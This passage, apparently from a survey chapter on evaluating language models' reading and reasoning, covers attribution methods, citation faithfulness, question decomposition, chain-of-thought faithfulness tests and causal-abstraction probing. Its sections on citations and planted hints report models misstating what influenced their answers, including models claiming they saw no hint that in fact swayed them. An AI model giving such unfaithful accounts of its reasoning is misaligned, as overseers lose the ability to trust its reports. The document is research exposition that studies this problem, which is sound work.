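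The researchers' second suggestion is that integrated gradients are faithful, but relying heavily on the comparison word is a weakness. BERT-small got an exact match on 87 per cent of the original questions containing "earlier", "first" or "older", but on only 28 per cent of the rest. Those three words appear 2.1 times as often in the training data as all the other comparison words. A small model might have learned to depend on these common words without learning to compare.

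The same figures have another possible explanation. For all three frequent words, the earlier date is the correct choice, since the older of two people has the earlier date of birth. A model that usually picked the earlier date, regardless of the question, would do well on questions with these words and badly on the others. If the test questions have the same mix of words as the training data, the earlier date is correct for about 68 per cent of the original questions and about 32 per cent of the reversed ones. We would then expect BERT-small to get 0.32 × 87 + 0.68 × 28 = 47 per cent of the reversed questions right, which is close to its F1 of 45.3.

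Such a habit could also explain the low occlusion score. If the model picks the earlier date by default, masking "earlier" doesn't change its answer, but replacing the word with "later" may. Occlusion would then miss a word that the model can use.

The researchers have not established either of their explanations, and they acknowledge that the second would cast doubt on using saliency scores to test reasoning. In this experiment, the edits are better evidence about the models than either set of scores.

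### From words to sentences

These methods are harder to use on large language models. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out that developers of closed models do not give outsiders access to gradients or attention weights. A language model also writes its answer over many steps, and *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that noise in gradient-based scores can build up across these steps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that evaluators also have to decide what to explain, such as one word of the response or all of it, and whether to score words, sentences or documents.

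Many researchers now remove whole sentences instead. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this in three steps:

1. Have the model answer from the full text.
2. Remove a random selection of sentences and measure the probability that the model would give the same response. Repeat this, for instance 32 times.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability from which sentences are present, using a technique that sets most of the weights to zero. Each sentence's weight is its score.

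Because a response usually depends on only a few sentences, the method takes fewer runs than removing each sentence in turn. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. The researchers tested it with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on three datasets, including HotpotQA. Removing the sentences the method scored highest generally reduced the probability of the response at least as much as removing those chosen by attention, gradients or similarity of meaning. Attention did almost as well for Llama but poorly for Phi.

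The method adds up the effects of separate sentences, so it can work poorly for multi-hop questions that need two facts together. Removing either fact may be as damaging as removing both, which a sum of separate weights represents badly.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sentences that caused a response from sentences that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and answers wrongly, their method can still find that sentence, while a search for supporting evidence may find nothing.

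### Testing citations

Many language models can cite the passages or sentences behind their answers. These citations are easy to read and require no access to the network, but they may not identify what the model used. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful only if the source also had a causal effect on the statement. A model that already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany could write this from memory, then cite a document that happens to agree.

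Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, used removal to choose better citations. For each statement, they compared its probability when the model saw only the cited sentences with its probability when those sentences were missing:

reward = log p(statement | only cited sentences) − log p(statement | text without cited sentences)

If these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is log 6, or about 1.8. The formula combines sufficiency and comprehensiveness in one number. Choosing high-reward citations and training on them raised an 8-billion-parameter model's citation F1 from 73.8 to 79.1 on a set of long-text tasks. However, that F1 relies on GPT-4o's judgments of whether the cited sentences supported the statements, so the gain is direct evidence of more correct citations, not more faithful ones.

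Wallat and colleagues tested faithfulness by taking a short phrase from an answer by the language model Command R+, adding it to a document that the model had not cited for that phrase, and running the model again. The model then cited the document 57 per cent of the time if it was relevant and 12 per cent of the time if it was chosen at random.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model answered "Heath Ledger" and cited an article about him. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the article was still available. In similar tests with relevant but uncited passages, the citation moved for 14.0, 14.8 and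 9.1 per cent of statements on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9 per cent on a set based on other web pages.

They also added a control that the earlier study lacked, a run without the planted words. When the model had already cited a passage for some other statement, it cited that passage 79 to 90 per cent of the time after planting. But it had cited all of these passages beforehand, so the high rates were not evidence that planting had worked. For relevant but uncited passages, the control rate was essentially zero, so a missing control does not explain why Wallat and colleagues' 57 per cent is so much higher. The two studies used different models and procedures, and the earlier one counted only answers in which the planted phrase reappeared.

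Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model citing the passage after planting may be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the passage now contains some of the answer's wording. The test shows that a few matching words can move a citation, but it doesn't show where the answer came from, which could have been the article or stored knowledge in both runs.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, asked 11 leading models to state what their answers had relied on. Each question included an answer suggested by the user, and the researchers also ran it four times without the suggestion. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present and in at most one of the four runs without it. Nine of the models reported relying on only 1 to 31 per cent of the influential suggestions. GPT-5.5 reported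 relying on 55 per cent of them, but also on 23 per cent of the suggestions that had made no difference.

To account for both kinds of error, the researchers averaged the share of influential suggestions that a model acknowledged and the share of other suggestions that it correctly left out. GPT-5.5 scored (0.55 + 0.77)/2 = 0.66. The 11 models scored between 0.50 and 0.66, and guessing would score 0.50. These scores are for users' suggestions, so they are only indirect evidence about passages. The researchers also tested a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with passages that argued for a wrong answer. It scored 0.66 before they trained it to report what had influenced it and between 0.77 and 0.84 afterwards.

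Even after such training, a model's statement about whether it used a source is less reliable than a test that runs the model again without the source. That test can also miss a source's influence, because a source that confirms what the model would have said anyway may affect its processing without changing the answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) concludes that evaluators have to look inside the model to tell whether it used a document.

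### Which information, but not which operation

The relevance condition concerns whether the model used particular information. If removing a word or sentence reliably changes the answer, and removing comparable text does not, that is good evidence that the model used it.

The scores do not show how the model used the information. In the toy model, integrated gradients gave identical scores for two different rules. Sundararajan and colleagues state that their method does not address how inputs interact or what logic the network uses.

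A model might respond to "earlier" by choosing the film whose year begins with 19. It would correctly choose *The Mask of Fu Manchu*. The words "earlier" and "1932" could both have high saliency scores, as they would for a model that compares the dates. If *Blind Shaft* had come out in 1951, the rule would fit both films, so the model could not choose between them.

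## Checking the model's intermediate answers and written reasoning

An evaluator who wants to know what a model did with the information can ask for its intermediate results, such as the two release dates in the film question or the bridge entity in a multi-hop question. The evaluator can ask about each step separately or read the steps the model writes before it answers.

### Asking about the parts

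Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) took the first approach, testing whether systems that answer multi-hop questions can also answer the simpler questions that make them up. They used 1,000 questions from HotpotQA. One asks what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective. A reader has to work out that the film is *End of Days*, then find the year of the promo, 1999.

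A model answered "1999" both to the full question and to one that named *End of Days*. But when asked in which film Schwarzenegger plays a former New York detective, it answered "True Lies", another of his films, mentioned in a distracting paragraph.

To produce the smaller questions, software split each original in two and annotators corrected the results. The researchers then tested three systems of the time. One of them, DecompRC, itself works by breaking questions into parts. Its results, with small differences in wording allowed, were:

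| | Both parts right | At least one part wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole question right** | 47.4%. The model can do the steps, but may not have used them here. | 29.6%. The model may have skipped a step, or the wording of a part may have confused it. |
| **Whole question wrong** | 4.0%. The model can find the facts but failed to combine them. | 19.0%. The failed part may explain the wrong answer. |

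DecompRC therefore got at least one part wrong in 38 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly. If only exact matches count as correct, the figure is 50 per cent for DecompRC and between 50 and 60 per cent for all three systems.

In the most common mismatch, as in the Schwarzenegger example, the model got the whole question and its second part right but the first part wrong. Tang and colleagues attribute this to word matching. "Guns N' Roses" is close to "1999" in the passage, so a model can find the year without identifying the film.

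Skipped steps cannot explain every mismatch. On 8.5 per cent of all questions, DecompRC answered the whole question and the first part correctly but got the second part wrong. The second part should be easier than the whole question, because it has the same answer and names the film outright. The change of wording presumably caused these failures, and may have caused some of the others too.

### Four steps instead of two

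Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*, applied the method to recent language models with 967 multiple-choice questions of four steps each. One question leads from a play to an Irish political party:

1. Who wrote *Candida*? Bernard Shaw.
2. What was Shaw's country of citizenship? Ireland.
3. How many different three-member committees can seven candidates form? 35.
4. Which Irish party dates from 35 years before 1968? Fine Gael.

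The models answered the full questions with and without written reasoning. They also answered each part separately, with the correct answers to earlier parts filled in. The scores for the parts below are without written reasoning:

| Model | Whole question, no reasoning | Whole question, with reasoning | Parts 1 to 3 | Part 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 70.8% | 85–87% | 66.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.4% | 73.1% | 87–91% | 68.5% |
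| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.9% | 72.6% | 86–89% | 66.2% |

When models answered all four parts of a question correctly but wrote out no reasoning, they got the full question right only about 60 per cent of the time. Asking them to write out their reasoning raised this by about 22 percentage points, but it made almost no difference when they had got three parts wrong, because writing out steps cannot supply missing facts.

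When DecompRC failed, it usually answered the whole question correctly but got a part wrong. These models often got the parts right but the whole question wrong, though the two tests are too different to show that models have changed in this way. Gu and colleagues discarded any question that at least two of four small models could answer, which probably removed many questions with easy shortcuts. Their questions also require arithmetic and come without a passage, so a wrong part may mean only that the model did not know a fact. A wrong part is better evidence of a reading failure in a reading test, where the passage supplies the facts.

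The fourth part was the hardest for every model, which Gu and colleagues interpret as a bottleneck in combining facts. The fourth part may be hard partly because it takes two steps. To reach Fine Gael, a model has to subtract 35 from 1968 and then recall which party dates from 1933. Errors carried over from earlier parts explain little of the difficulty. Without written reasoning, the average error rate on the fourth part was about 28 per cent when models received the correct earlier answers and 33 per cent when they had to use their own.

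A model that correctly answers every part of a question may still take a shortcut on the full question, because it need not use the same steps there. The reasoning it writes for the full question is closer to what the evaluator wants to assess, but whether that reasoning is valid is a separate issue from whether it faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer.

Written reasoning can be valid without being faithful, or the reverse. A model might choose *The Mask of Fu Manchu* because it comes second in the question, then write that 1932 is earlier than 2003. That reasoning is valid but unfaithful. If the model instead wrote that the second film is usually the older one, its reasoning would be faithful but invalid.

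### Right answers with faulty reasoning

Yu and colleagues checked validity by hand in PRELUDE, the benchmark of invented backstories. Each item describes a supposed event in a character's life before a novel begins, and the model must judge whether it is consistent with the novel. Two language models wrote the backstories for characters in 13 novels, including *Rebecca* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*. Four annotators who knew the books labelled 795 items, 434 as consistent and 361 as contradictory. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. According to the researchers' analysis, 88 per cent of the items require evidence from more than one part of the book.

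Three other people, also familiar with the books, judged 100 of the items. The researchers compared them with several AI systems on the same items and checked the reasoning behind the answers:

| Who answered | Text supplied | Right answer | Right answer and valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 68.7% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 65.0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Excerpts | 66.0% | 47% |
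| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Excerpts | 66.3% | 47% |
| OpenAI's Deep Research | Web search | 63% | 51% |
| People | Book | 82% | 79% |

For the Gemini and DeepSeek models, the third column averages three runs, while the last column covers only the most accurate run. Even on that run, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave valid reasoning for fewer than two-thirds of its right answers, while people did so for 79 of their 82.

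One item comes from *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, a Chinese historical novel. In the backstory, the young warrior Taishi Ci rescues Wu Anguo, a gate captain from Beihai, who rewards him with a copy of a famous treatise on strategy. The annotators labelled this a contradiction because the novel portrays both men as fighters with no interest in strategy. A model also answered "contradict", but its reason was that Wu Anguo appears only at the battle of Hulao Pass and so could not have served in Beihai. That reason is wrong, because in the novel he fights at Hulao Pass with Beihai's forces.

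The model's reason is clearly wrong, but the annotators' reason is an interpretation that another careful reader might dispute. Some judgements of validity in PRELUDE will therefore depend on taste.

A model can also easily be right by luck when a question has only two possible answers. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had reasoned validly on 43 items and guessed at random on the other 57, it would have scored about 43 + 28.5 = 71.5 per cent, close to its actual score. The gap between the two columns would probably be smaller on questions with more possible answers.

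Gemini 2.5 Pro's result is weak evidence about reading, because the model did not have the book. When it received excerpts, its accuracy fell to 63.3 per cent. The results for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are more relevant, because both models received excerpts. Their rate of right answers was about 19 percentage points higher than their rate of right answers with valid reasoning.

### How to count a flawed step

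Some researchers use language models to check reasoning on a larger scale. Advani (2026) collected 10,734 responses from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*. In one example, a model asked for 15 per cent of 80 multiplies 80 by 0.2 and gets 12. The answer is right only because two mistakes cancel out. The model should have multiplied by 0.15, and 80 × 0.2 is 16.

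Mistral-7B's reasoning was flawed in 50 per cent of its correct answers, Llama-3-8B's in 55 per cent and Qwen-2.5-7B's in 69 per cent. The average was highest on HotpotQA, at 68 per cent.

These figures depend heavily on the scoring. Three language models gave each step 1 point if it was correct, 0.5 if it was partly flawed and 0 if it was wrong. Advani averaged the points and classed any response below 0.8 as flawed. The same mistake can therefore count differently depending on how many steps surround it:

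| Response | Average | Classed as flawed? |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps, one partly flawed | 1.5/2 = 0.75 | Yes |
| Four steps, one wrong | 3/4 = 0.75 | Yes |
| Six steps, one wrong | 5/6 = 0.83 | No |

A six-step argument passes even if the answer depends on its one wrong step. Advani acknowledges that averaging can miss such failures, and chose the cut-off after trying values from 0.7 to 0.9. The judges agreed reasonably well (kappa = 0.66), but they could all miss the same errors.

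The HotpotQA figure also only partly measures reading, because the models received relevant text in just one of the four conditions. In that condition, the quality of their reasoning on HotpotQA improved by half to nearly one standard deviation.

Averaging also penalises a model that makes a mistake and then corrects it. This matters more for models trained to write long reasoning. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared such models with ordinary versions, all with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The reasoning models corrected themselves in roughly 21 to 55 per cent of responses, compared with 3 to 15 per cent for the ordinary models. Among responses to a set of mathematics problems that contained at least one failure, the reasoning models reached the right answer in 40.8 per cent and the ordinary models in 17.8 per cent.

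Some of those recoveries are good reasoning, since a person who notices and fixes a mistake has a valid reason for the final answer. Others are lucky guesses, which the researchers also count as a type of failure. To tell the two apart, an evaluator needs to check whether the final answer still depends on an uncorrected mistake.

GPT-4o labelled the failures in that study after seeing the correct answers. A judge with access to the correct answers may rate the reasoning behind a right answer too generously. Showing the judge the passage but not the correct answer would reduce this risk.

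*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) offers some direct evidence about how reliably models judge reasoning. The study asked ten leading models to write a correct answer with a deliberately wrong justification, then judge their own work. Agreement between the two steps averaged 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which for a yes-or-no judgement means agreeing about 79 per cent of the time. A disagreement doesn't show which step failed, because the model may have written a sound justification by mistake or overlooked an unsound one. Either way, evaluators should check a sample of a model judge's verdicts by hand.

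### Stronger models on a different task

Larger models may give wrong reasons for right answers far less often. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and several other models on definitions from an international standard. They left some definitions intact and altered others by removing a phrase or replacing words. The models had to decide whether each definition was correct and explain why.

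The researchers read the explanations for 100 correct answers from each model, half of them about intact definitions and half about altered ones. Depending on the model and the type of definition, 0 to 20 per cent of the explanations used wrong reasoning. GPT-5.2 made no such mistakes when it used its built-in reasoning. Without it, 16 per cent of its explanations for intact definitions and 12 per cent for altered ones were wrong. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 20 and 12 per cent.

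These rates are well below Advani's 50 to 69 per cent, but stronger models are not the only reason. Ejaz and colleagues judged each explanation as a whole rather than step by step, and a short explanation of a definition has fewer opportunities for error than a multi-step solution.

They also found the reverse mismatch, wrong answers with accurate reasoning. In 62 per cent of the sampled cases where Opus 4.6 accepted an altered definition, its explanation showed some awareness of the flaw but treated it as acceptable. An evaluator who looked only at the answers would conclude that the model had failed to detect the flaw.

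The standard defines standby redundancy as the use of spare elements that stay inactive until a failure occurs "in a primary element". In one case, the researchers deleted the quoted phrase. GPT-5.2 accepted the shortened definition but included the missing words in its explanation. It had apparently read what it expected to find, and a similar problem occurs in reading tests.

Accurate explanations can also be misleading. GPT-5.2 with reasoning rejected 96 per cent of the altered definitions, and every sampled explanation for those rejections identified a real fault. But it also rejected 67 per cent of the intact definitions, so it might have rejected many of the altered ones even without finding the fault. Valid explanations therefore don't establish that the model rejected those definitions because of their faults.

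### Planting a hint

An evaluator can test whether written reasoning is faithful by giving the model a bad reason for an answer and checking whether the model reports using that reason. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that text suggesting an answer could sway language models without appearing in their explanations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran similar tests on models trained for reasoning. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases from earlier work in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in a question, although a hint had affected their answers.

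Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, set out the procedure and repeated it:

1. Record the model's answer to a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask again, adding that a Stanford professor favours a different option, which the evaluator picks at random.
3. If the model switches to that option, check whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

They tried this with three small models on three sets of questions. They also used two less obvious hints, one in the question's formatting and one in hidden-looking data. In every combination, the reasoning left out the hint in at least 80 per cent of cases where the model had switched answers.

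Zaman and Srivastava object to calling all of this reasoning unfaithful. No short text can list everything that influenced a network's output, so reasoning that omits the hint may be merely incomplete. To test this, they generated 128 responses per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of responses that switched to the suggested answer, c is the number of those that mentioned the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. The researchers averaged the result over questions. With the professor hint, the small model Gemma-3-4B reached almost 0.9 for k = 16. The other two models stayed below 0.5, and extra responses hardly helped with the less obvious hints.

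A faithful@16 score of 0.9 is possible even when few responses mention the hint. Suppose all 128 responses to a question switch and 16 of them mention the professor. Then faithful@16 is about 0.90, but faithful@1 is 16/128 = 0.125, so someone who reads a single response has only a one in eight chance of learning about the hint.

The researchers found stronger evidence when they replaced the reasoning with three dots in responses that had not mentioned the hint. This changed more than 20 per cent of the answers in many settings, and 60 per cent in one. Where the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to it without mentioning the hint. The professor's opinion may have led the model to argue for the suggested option, and those arguments may then have produced the answer.

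This is a fair objection to the word "unfaithful", but it does not help someone judging a reading model. If the model changes its answer from "Germany" to "United States" because of a professor's opinion, then uses the passage to justify the new answer, its explanation omits the fact the evaluator most needs. A model could also get a right answer from a hint and leave the hint out of its explanation.

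Evaluators should also read the model's reasoning rather than relying on the explanation in its final response. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the reasoning with the final response in open reasoning models that had received hints. The two diverged in 38.7 per cent of cases when the hint appealed to a tendency to agree with the user, and in more than 60 per cent for some other kinds of hint. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a test that inserts an influence into the model's reasoning and checks whether the model discloses it. For example, the inserted sentence tells the model to avoid mentioning Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name.

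### Changing the reasoning

Another approach is to alter the written steps and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did this with a 175-billion-parameter model. In one problem, 30 per cent of a population own a television, and 24 per cent of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly answered 7.2 per cent. The researchers then changed 24 to 20 in its reasoning and let it continue from there. It calculated 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent instead, so the written steps had affected its answer.

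They also cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer at once. From these results they calculated a score, which is 0 if the answer never changes and rises the more often it does. They scored the planted mistakes in the same way:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Score, reasoning cut short | Score, mistake added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
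| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Easier school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the science questions, the model nearly always gave the same answer with or without its reasoning. It seems to have reached an answer before writing the steps. This removes the main reason to trust the steps, though it does not prove they were unfaithful, because the model could have gone through similar steps internally.

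Two further tests ruled out other ways the reasoning might have helped. Replacing it with rows of dots did not raise accuracy, so extra computation alone did not help the model. Rewording it barely changed performance, so the useful information was not hidden in the choice of words.

The last sentence of the written reasoning often states the answer, so when the reasoning is cut short, a model that only copied that sentence would appear to depend on all of it. Changing an early step and letting the model continue, as Lanham and colleagues did with the televisions, is a better test of whether later steps depend on earlier ones.

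People cannot reliably tell which steps in a model's written reasoning matter by reading them. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, took reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on easy mathematics problems, removed one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. They then asked 80 people with university degrees to pick, from four earlier sentences, the one whose removal had changed the later sentence. The participants were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. On the questions where at least half of them chose the same answer, that answer was right only about 40 per cent of the time.

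In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the sentence to explain is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although most readers would look for an earlier sentence that gives the distance. Removing the sentence about the distance had no effect, presumably because the model could still find the figure in the problem.

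This example also shows the limits of the experiment. Without the remark about breaking the problem down, the model began its next sentence differently, but it may well have reached the same total of 540 metres. Levy and colleagues measured what influenced the next sentence, not the final answer. Their results are a good reason not to infer a model's process from how its reasoning reads, but they do not show that the calculations in that reasoning were irrelevant to the answer.

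### When the model needs to write the steps

Written reasoning is more informative when the model cannot do the task without it. If a model fails when it has to answer at once, succeeds when it writes out the steps, and changes its answer when someone changes a step, it probably relies heavily on the steps. Lanham and colleagues suggest this is one reason the algebra problems gave the highest scores. They also found that larger models tended to produce less faithful reasoning on most tasks, as one would expect if larger models need the steps less.

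The explanation does not fit every task. On the logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet the answers depended on it more than they did on any other task except algebra. An evaluator who shows that a model depends on its reasoning therefore still has to check that the reasoning is valid.

An evaluator could combine these checks on the Guns N' Roses question by first confirming that the model fails without written reasoning, then replacing "End of Days" with "True Lies" in its reasoning and letting it continue. If the model then looks for a song from *True Lies*, or notices the error and corrects it, it is using the film to find the year. If it writes "1999" without comment, it probably did not need the film to answer.

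Many reading questions would fail the first condition because a capable model can answer them immediately. It may even combine two facts without writing either down. For those questions, the model's written reasoning is weak evidence of how it reached the answer, even if the steps look sensible.

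## Looking for the steps inside the network

A model may carry out reasoning steps internally even if it writes none before it answers. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) calls this implicit reasoning and notes that observers can study it only indirectly. For the film question, an evaluator would look for the two release dates inside the network, then test whether the answer depends on them.

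BERT and most language models are transformers, networks that process a text in layers. At each layer, the network has a list of numbers for every word or piece of a word, computed from the lists in the layer below. These lists are the model's internal states. In the lowest layer, the state for a film's title reflects little more than the title. In higher layers, it may also encode the release date, which the network has copied from elsewhere in the passage. As with gradients, outsiders can access these states only in open models.

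### Information that is present and information that is used

Probing is a common way to find out what a state contains. The evaluator collects states from many passages, labels each with the fact of interest, such as a release date, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the state. If the probe works on passages that were not used to train it, the states contain the date in some form.

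A powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network has worked out. To allow for this, researchers train a similar probe on arbitrary labels and subtract its accuracy from the original probe's. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* that a simple probe may also fail when the information is present, because it is in a form or at a position the probe cannot read.

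Even clear evidence that a state contains "1932" does not show that the network uses this information, because it could have no effect on any later layer. To test for use, the evaluator has to intervene by changing the state while the model is running and checking whether the answer changes.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, found a case where the two methods disagree. They fine-tuned BERT on the same kind of task as SNLI, judging how one sentence relates to another. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The model is meant to compare matching phrases, such as the sentences' objects, and combine the results.

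Probes detected the relation between the two objects at nearly every location the researchers examined, and correcting for the probes' own learning made no real difference. Interventions showed that the network used this relation at only a few of those locations. The best match was in the fourth layer, at the adjective position in the first sentence's object. The probes alone would not have shown which copy of this intermediate result affected the answer.

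### Turning the expected reasoning into a causal model

The interventions in that study were part of a method called causal abstraction, which has three stages:

1. Write the expected reasoning as a small causal model, in which each variable depends on earlier ones.
2. Match each variable to an internal state of the network, usually by trying many candidates.
3. Run the network on two inputs, copy the matched state from the second run into the first, and let the first run finish. Make the same substitution in the causal model and compare the outputs.

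The third stage is an interchange intervention, or swap. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, stores the result and then adds the third. For the input (1, 2, 3), the output is 6. If the evaluator replaces the stored sum with the one from (4, 5, 6), the output should be (4 + 5) + 3 = 12.

This swap alone is weak evidence, because a network that stored the sum of the last two numbers would also output 12 (1 + (5 + 6) = 12). If the second input were (4, 5, 9), the original hypothesis would still predict 12, but the alternative would predict 15. Geiger and colleagues require the outputs to match for every pair of inputs, which rules out such coincidences.

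Real networks rarely match a causal model perfectly, so researchers often report interchange intervention accuracy. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines this as the proportion of swaps for which the network and the causal model give the same output. This measure can be misleading if many swaps should leave the answer unchanged. Suppose the causal model predicts a new answer for 40 swaps out of 100. Even if the swapped state had no influence on the network's output, that output would still agree with the causal model's on the other 60. The evaluator should report accuracy on those 40 separately.

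Geiger and colleagues paired 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly, which gave a million ordered pairs. They then looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap worked and at least one changed the answer. BERT, which had scored 88.5 per cent on the task, had a substantial set for almost every phrase they tested. The sets were much smaller for an older kind of network that had scored 46.3 per cent. The conclusion holds only for the examples in these sets. The researchers also tested each phrase with its own causal model, so they did not show that BERT carries out the whole procedure at once.

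### Swapping a release date

The film question needs a causal model with three variables: the date of *Blind Shaft*, the date of *The Mask of Fu Manchu* and the comparison word. These are the inputs to the last step of Ray Choudhury and colleagues' three-step scheme. When the dates are 2003 and 1932 and the comparison word is "earlier", the answer is *The Mask of Fu Manchu*.

The evaluator runs the model on another question whose second film came out in 2010, and copies the state matched to that date into the original run. The passage still gives 1932, but the causal model now compares 2003 with 2010, so the answer should flip to *Blind Shaft*. Other swaps can separate this method from a shortcut that picks the film whose year begins with 19:

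| Date replaced | New value | If the model compares dates | If it looks for a year beginning with 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | *The Mask of Fu Manchu* | *The Mask of Fu Manchu* |
| Second film | 2010 | *Blind Shaft* | No film fits |
| Second film | 1950 | *The Mask of Fu Manchu* | *The Mask of Fu Manchu* |
| First film | 1899 | *Blind Shaft* | *The Mask of Fu Manchu* |

The swap to 1950 is a control, because a state from another run might change the answer to the other film just by disrupting the network. If the answer flips for 2010 but not for 1950, disruption is an unlikely explanation.

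The location of the swap also matters. In the lowest layer, replacing the state for "1932" has the same effect as editing the passage. A swap at the film's title in the question is more informative, because the date can influence the answer from that position only if the network has already connected it with the film.

Swaps can also help explain wrong answers. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give three conditions for saying that a state represents something: it carries the information, the system uses that information for the task, and the state can be wrong. Suppose a model wrongly answers *Blind Shaft*, and the state for the second film's date holds 2010, the date of another film in the passage. If replacing it with the correct date, 1932, fixes the answer, the comparison works and the model's mistake was in finding the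 date.

### Connecting names with facts in a passage

A model that compares the dates of two films has to keep each date attached to the right title. Researchers call this binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied it in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* using short passages. In one passage, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to say which city Bob lives in. It gets Bob's country from the passage and the name of the capital from stored knowledge.

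They proposed that the model gives each pair a tag, much like a serial number. Alice and France share one tag, and Bob and Thailand share another. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country with Bob's tag. They also proposed that the tag is simply added to the rest of the state:

state for a country = content for that country + tag for its pair

If so, subtracting the average state for the first country from the average state for the second should cancel out the particular countries and leave the difference between the tags. The researchers added this difference to the first country's state and subtracted it from the second's, which should exchange the tags without changing the countries. They did the same with the names. The table shows how often LLaMA-30B, a model with about 30 billion parameters, then answered according to the passage:

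| Tags exchanged | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| Names only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

The last row is the most convincing because the second exchange restored the original pairing. If the first exchange had merely damaged the model, the second should have made things worse. Adding random vectors instead left accuracy at 97 per cent or higher in every condition.

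Feng and Steinhardt found such tags in every sufficiently large model they tested from the Pythia and LLaMA families. Tags from one task also worked in others. However, they found one question-answering task in which the model used a different method.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks. In longer passages, retrieving an entity by its place in the sequence worked well near the beginning and end of the text but was unreliable in the middle. A passage with only two people has no middle, so it could not have revealed this weakness. The models also used two other mechanisms, one based on the word paired with the answer and one that points directly to the answer.

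Feng and Steinhardt studied how the model stores a pairing but not how it works one out, which is the main limitation for someone judging a reading model. In their passages, each person's country is in the same sentence as their name, so a crude rule based on distance would produce the right pairs. The model could use its tags perfectly and still fail on the Strauss passage, where it first has to work out who "He" is. Swaps on passages with pronouns or misleading word order would test how the model works out the pairs.

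The facts in these experiments also stay fixed. In the story about Rover, the dog starts in the yard and ends up in the house, so a reader has to update their situation model along the way. A network that tags Rover and the yard as a pair must later replace that link or give priority to a newer one, and experiments with unchanging facts do not show whether it can.

### Two steps within a passage

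Binding covers a single lookup, but a multi-hop question uses the result of one lookup to start another. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this with very short passages. Three sentences give people's birth years, and three more link other people to them, as in "Bob was born in the same year as Ann." The model has to complete "Bob was born in the year of" without writing any intermediate steps. Guessing among the three years would be correct 33.3 per cent of the time.

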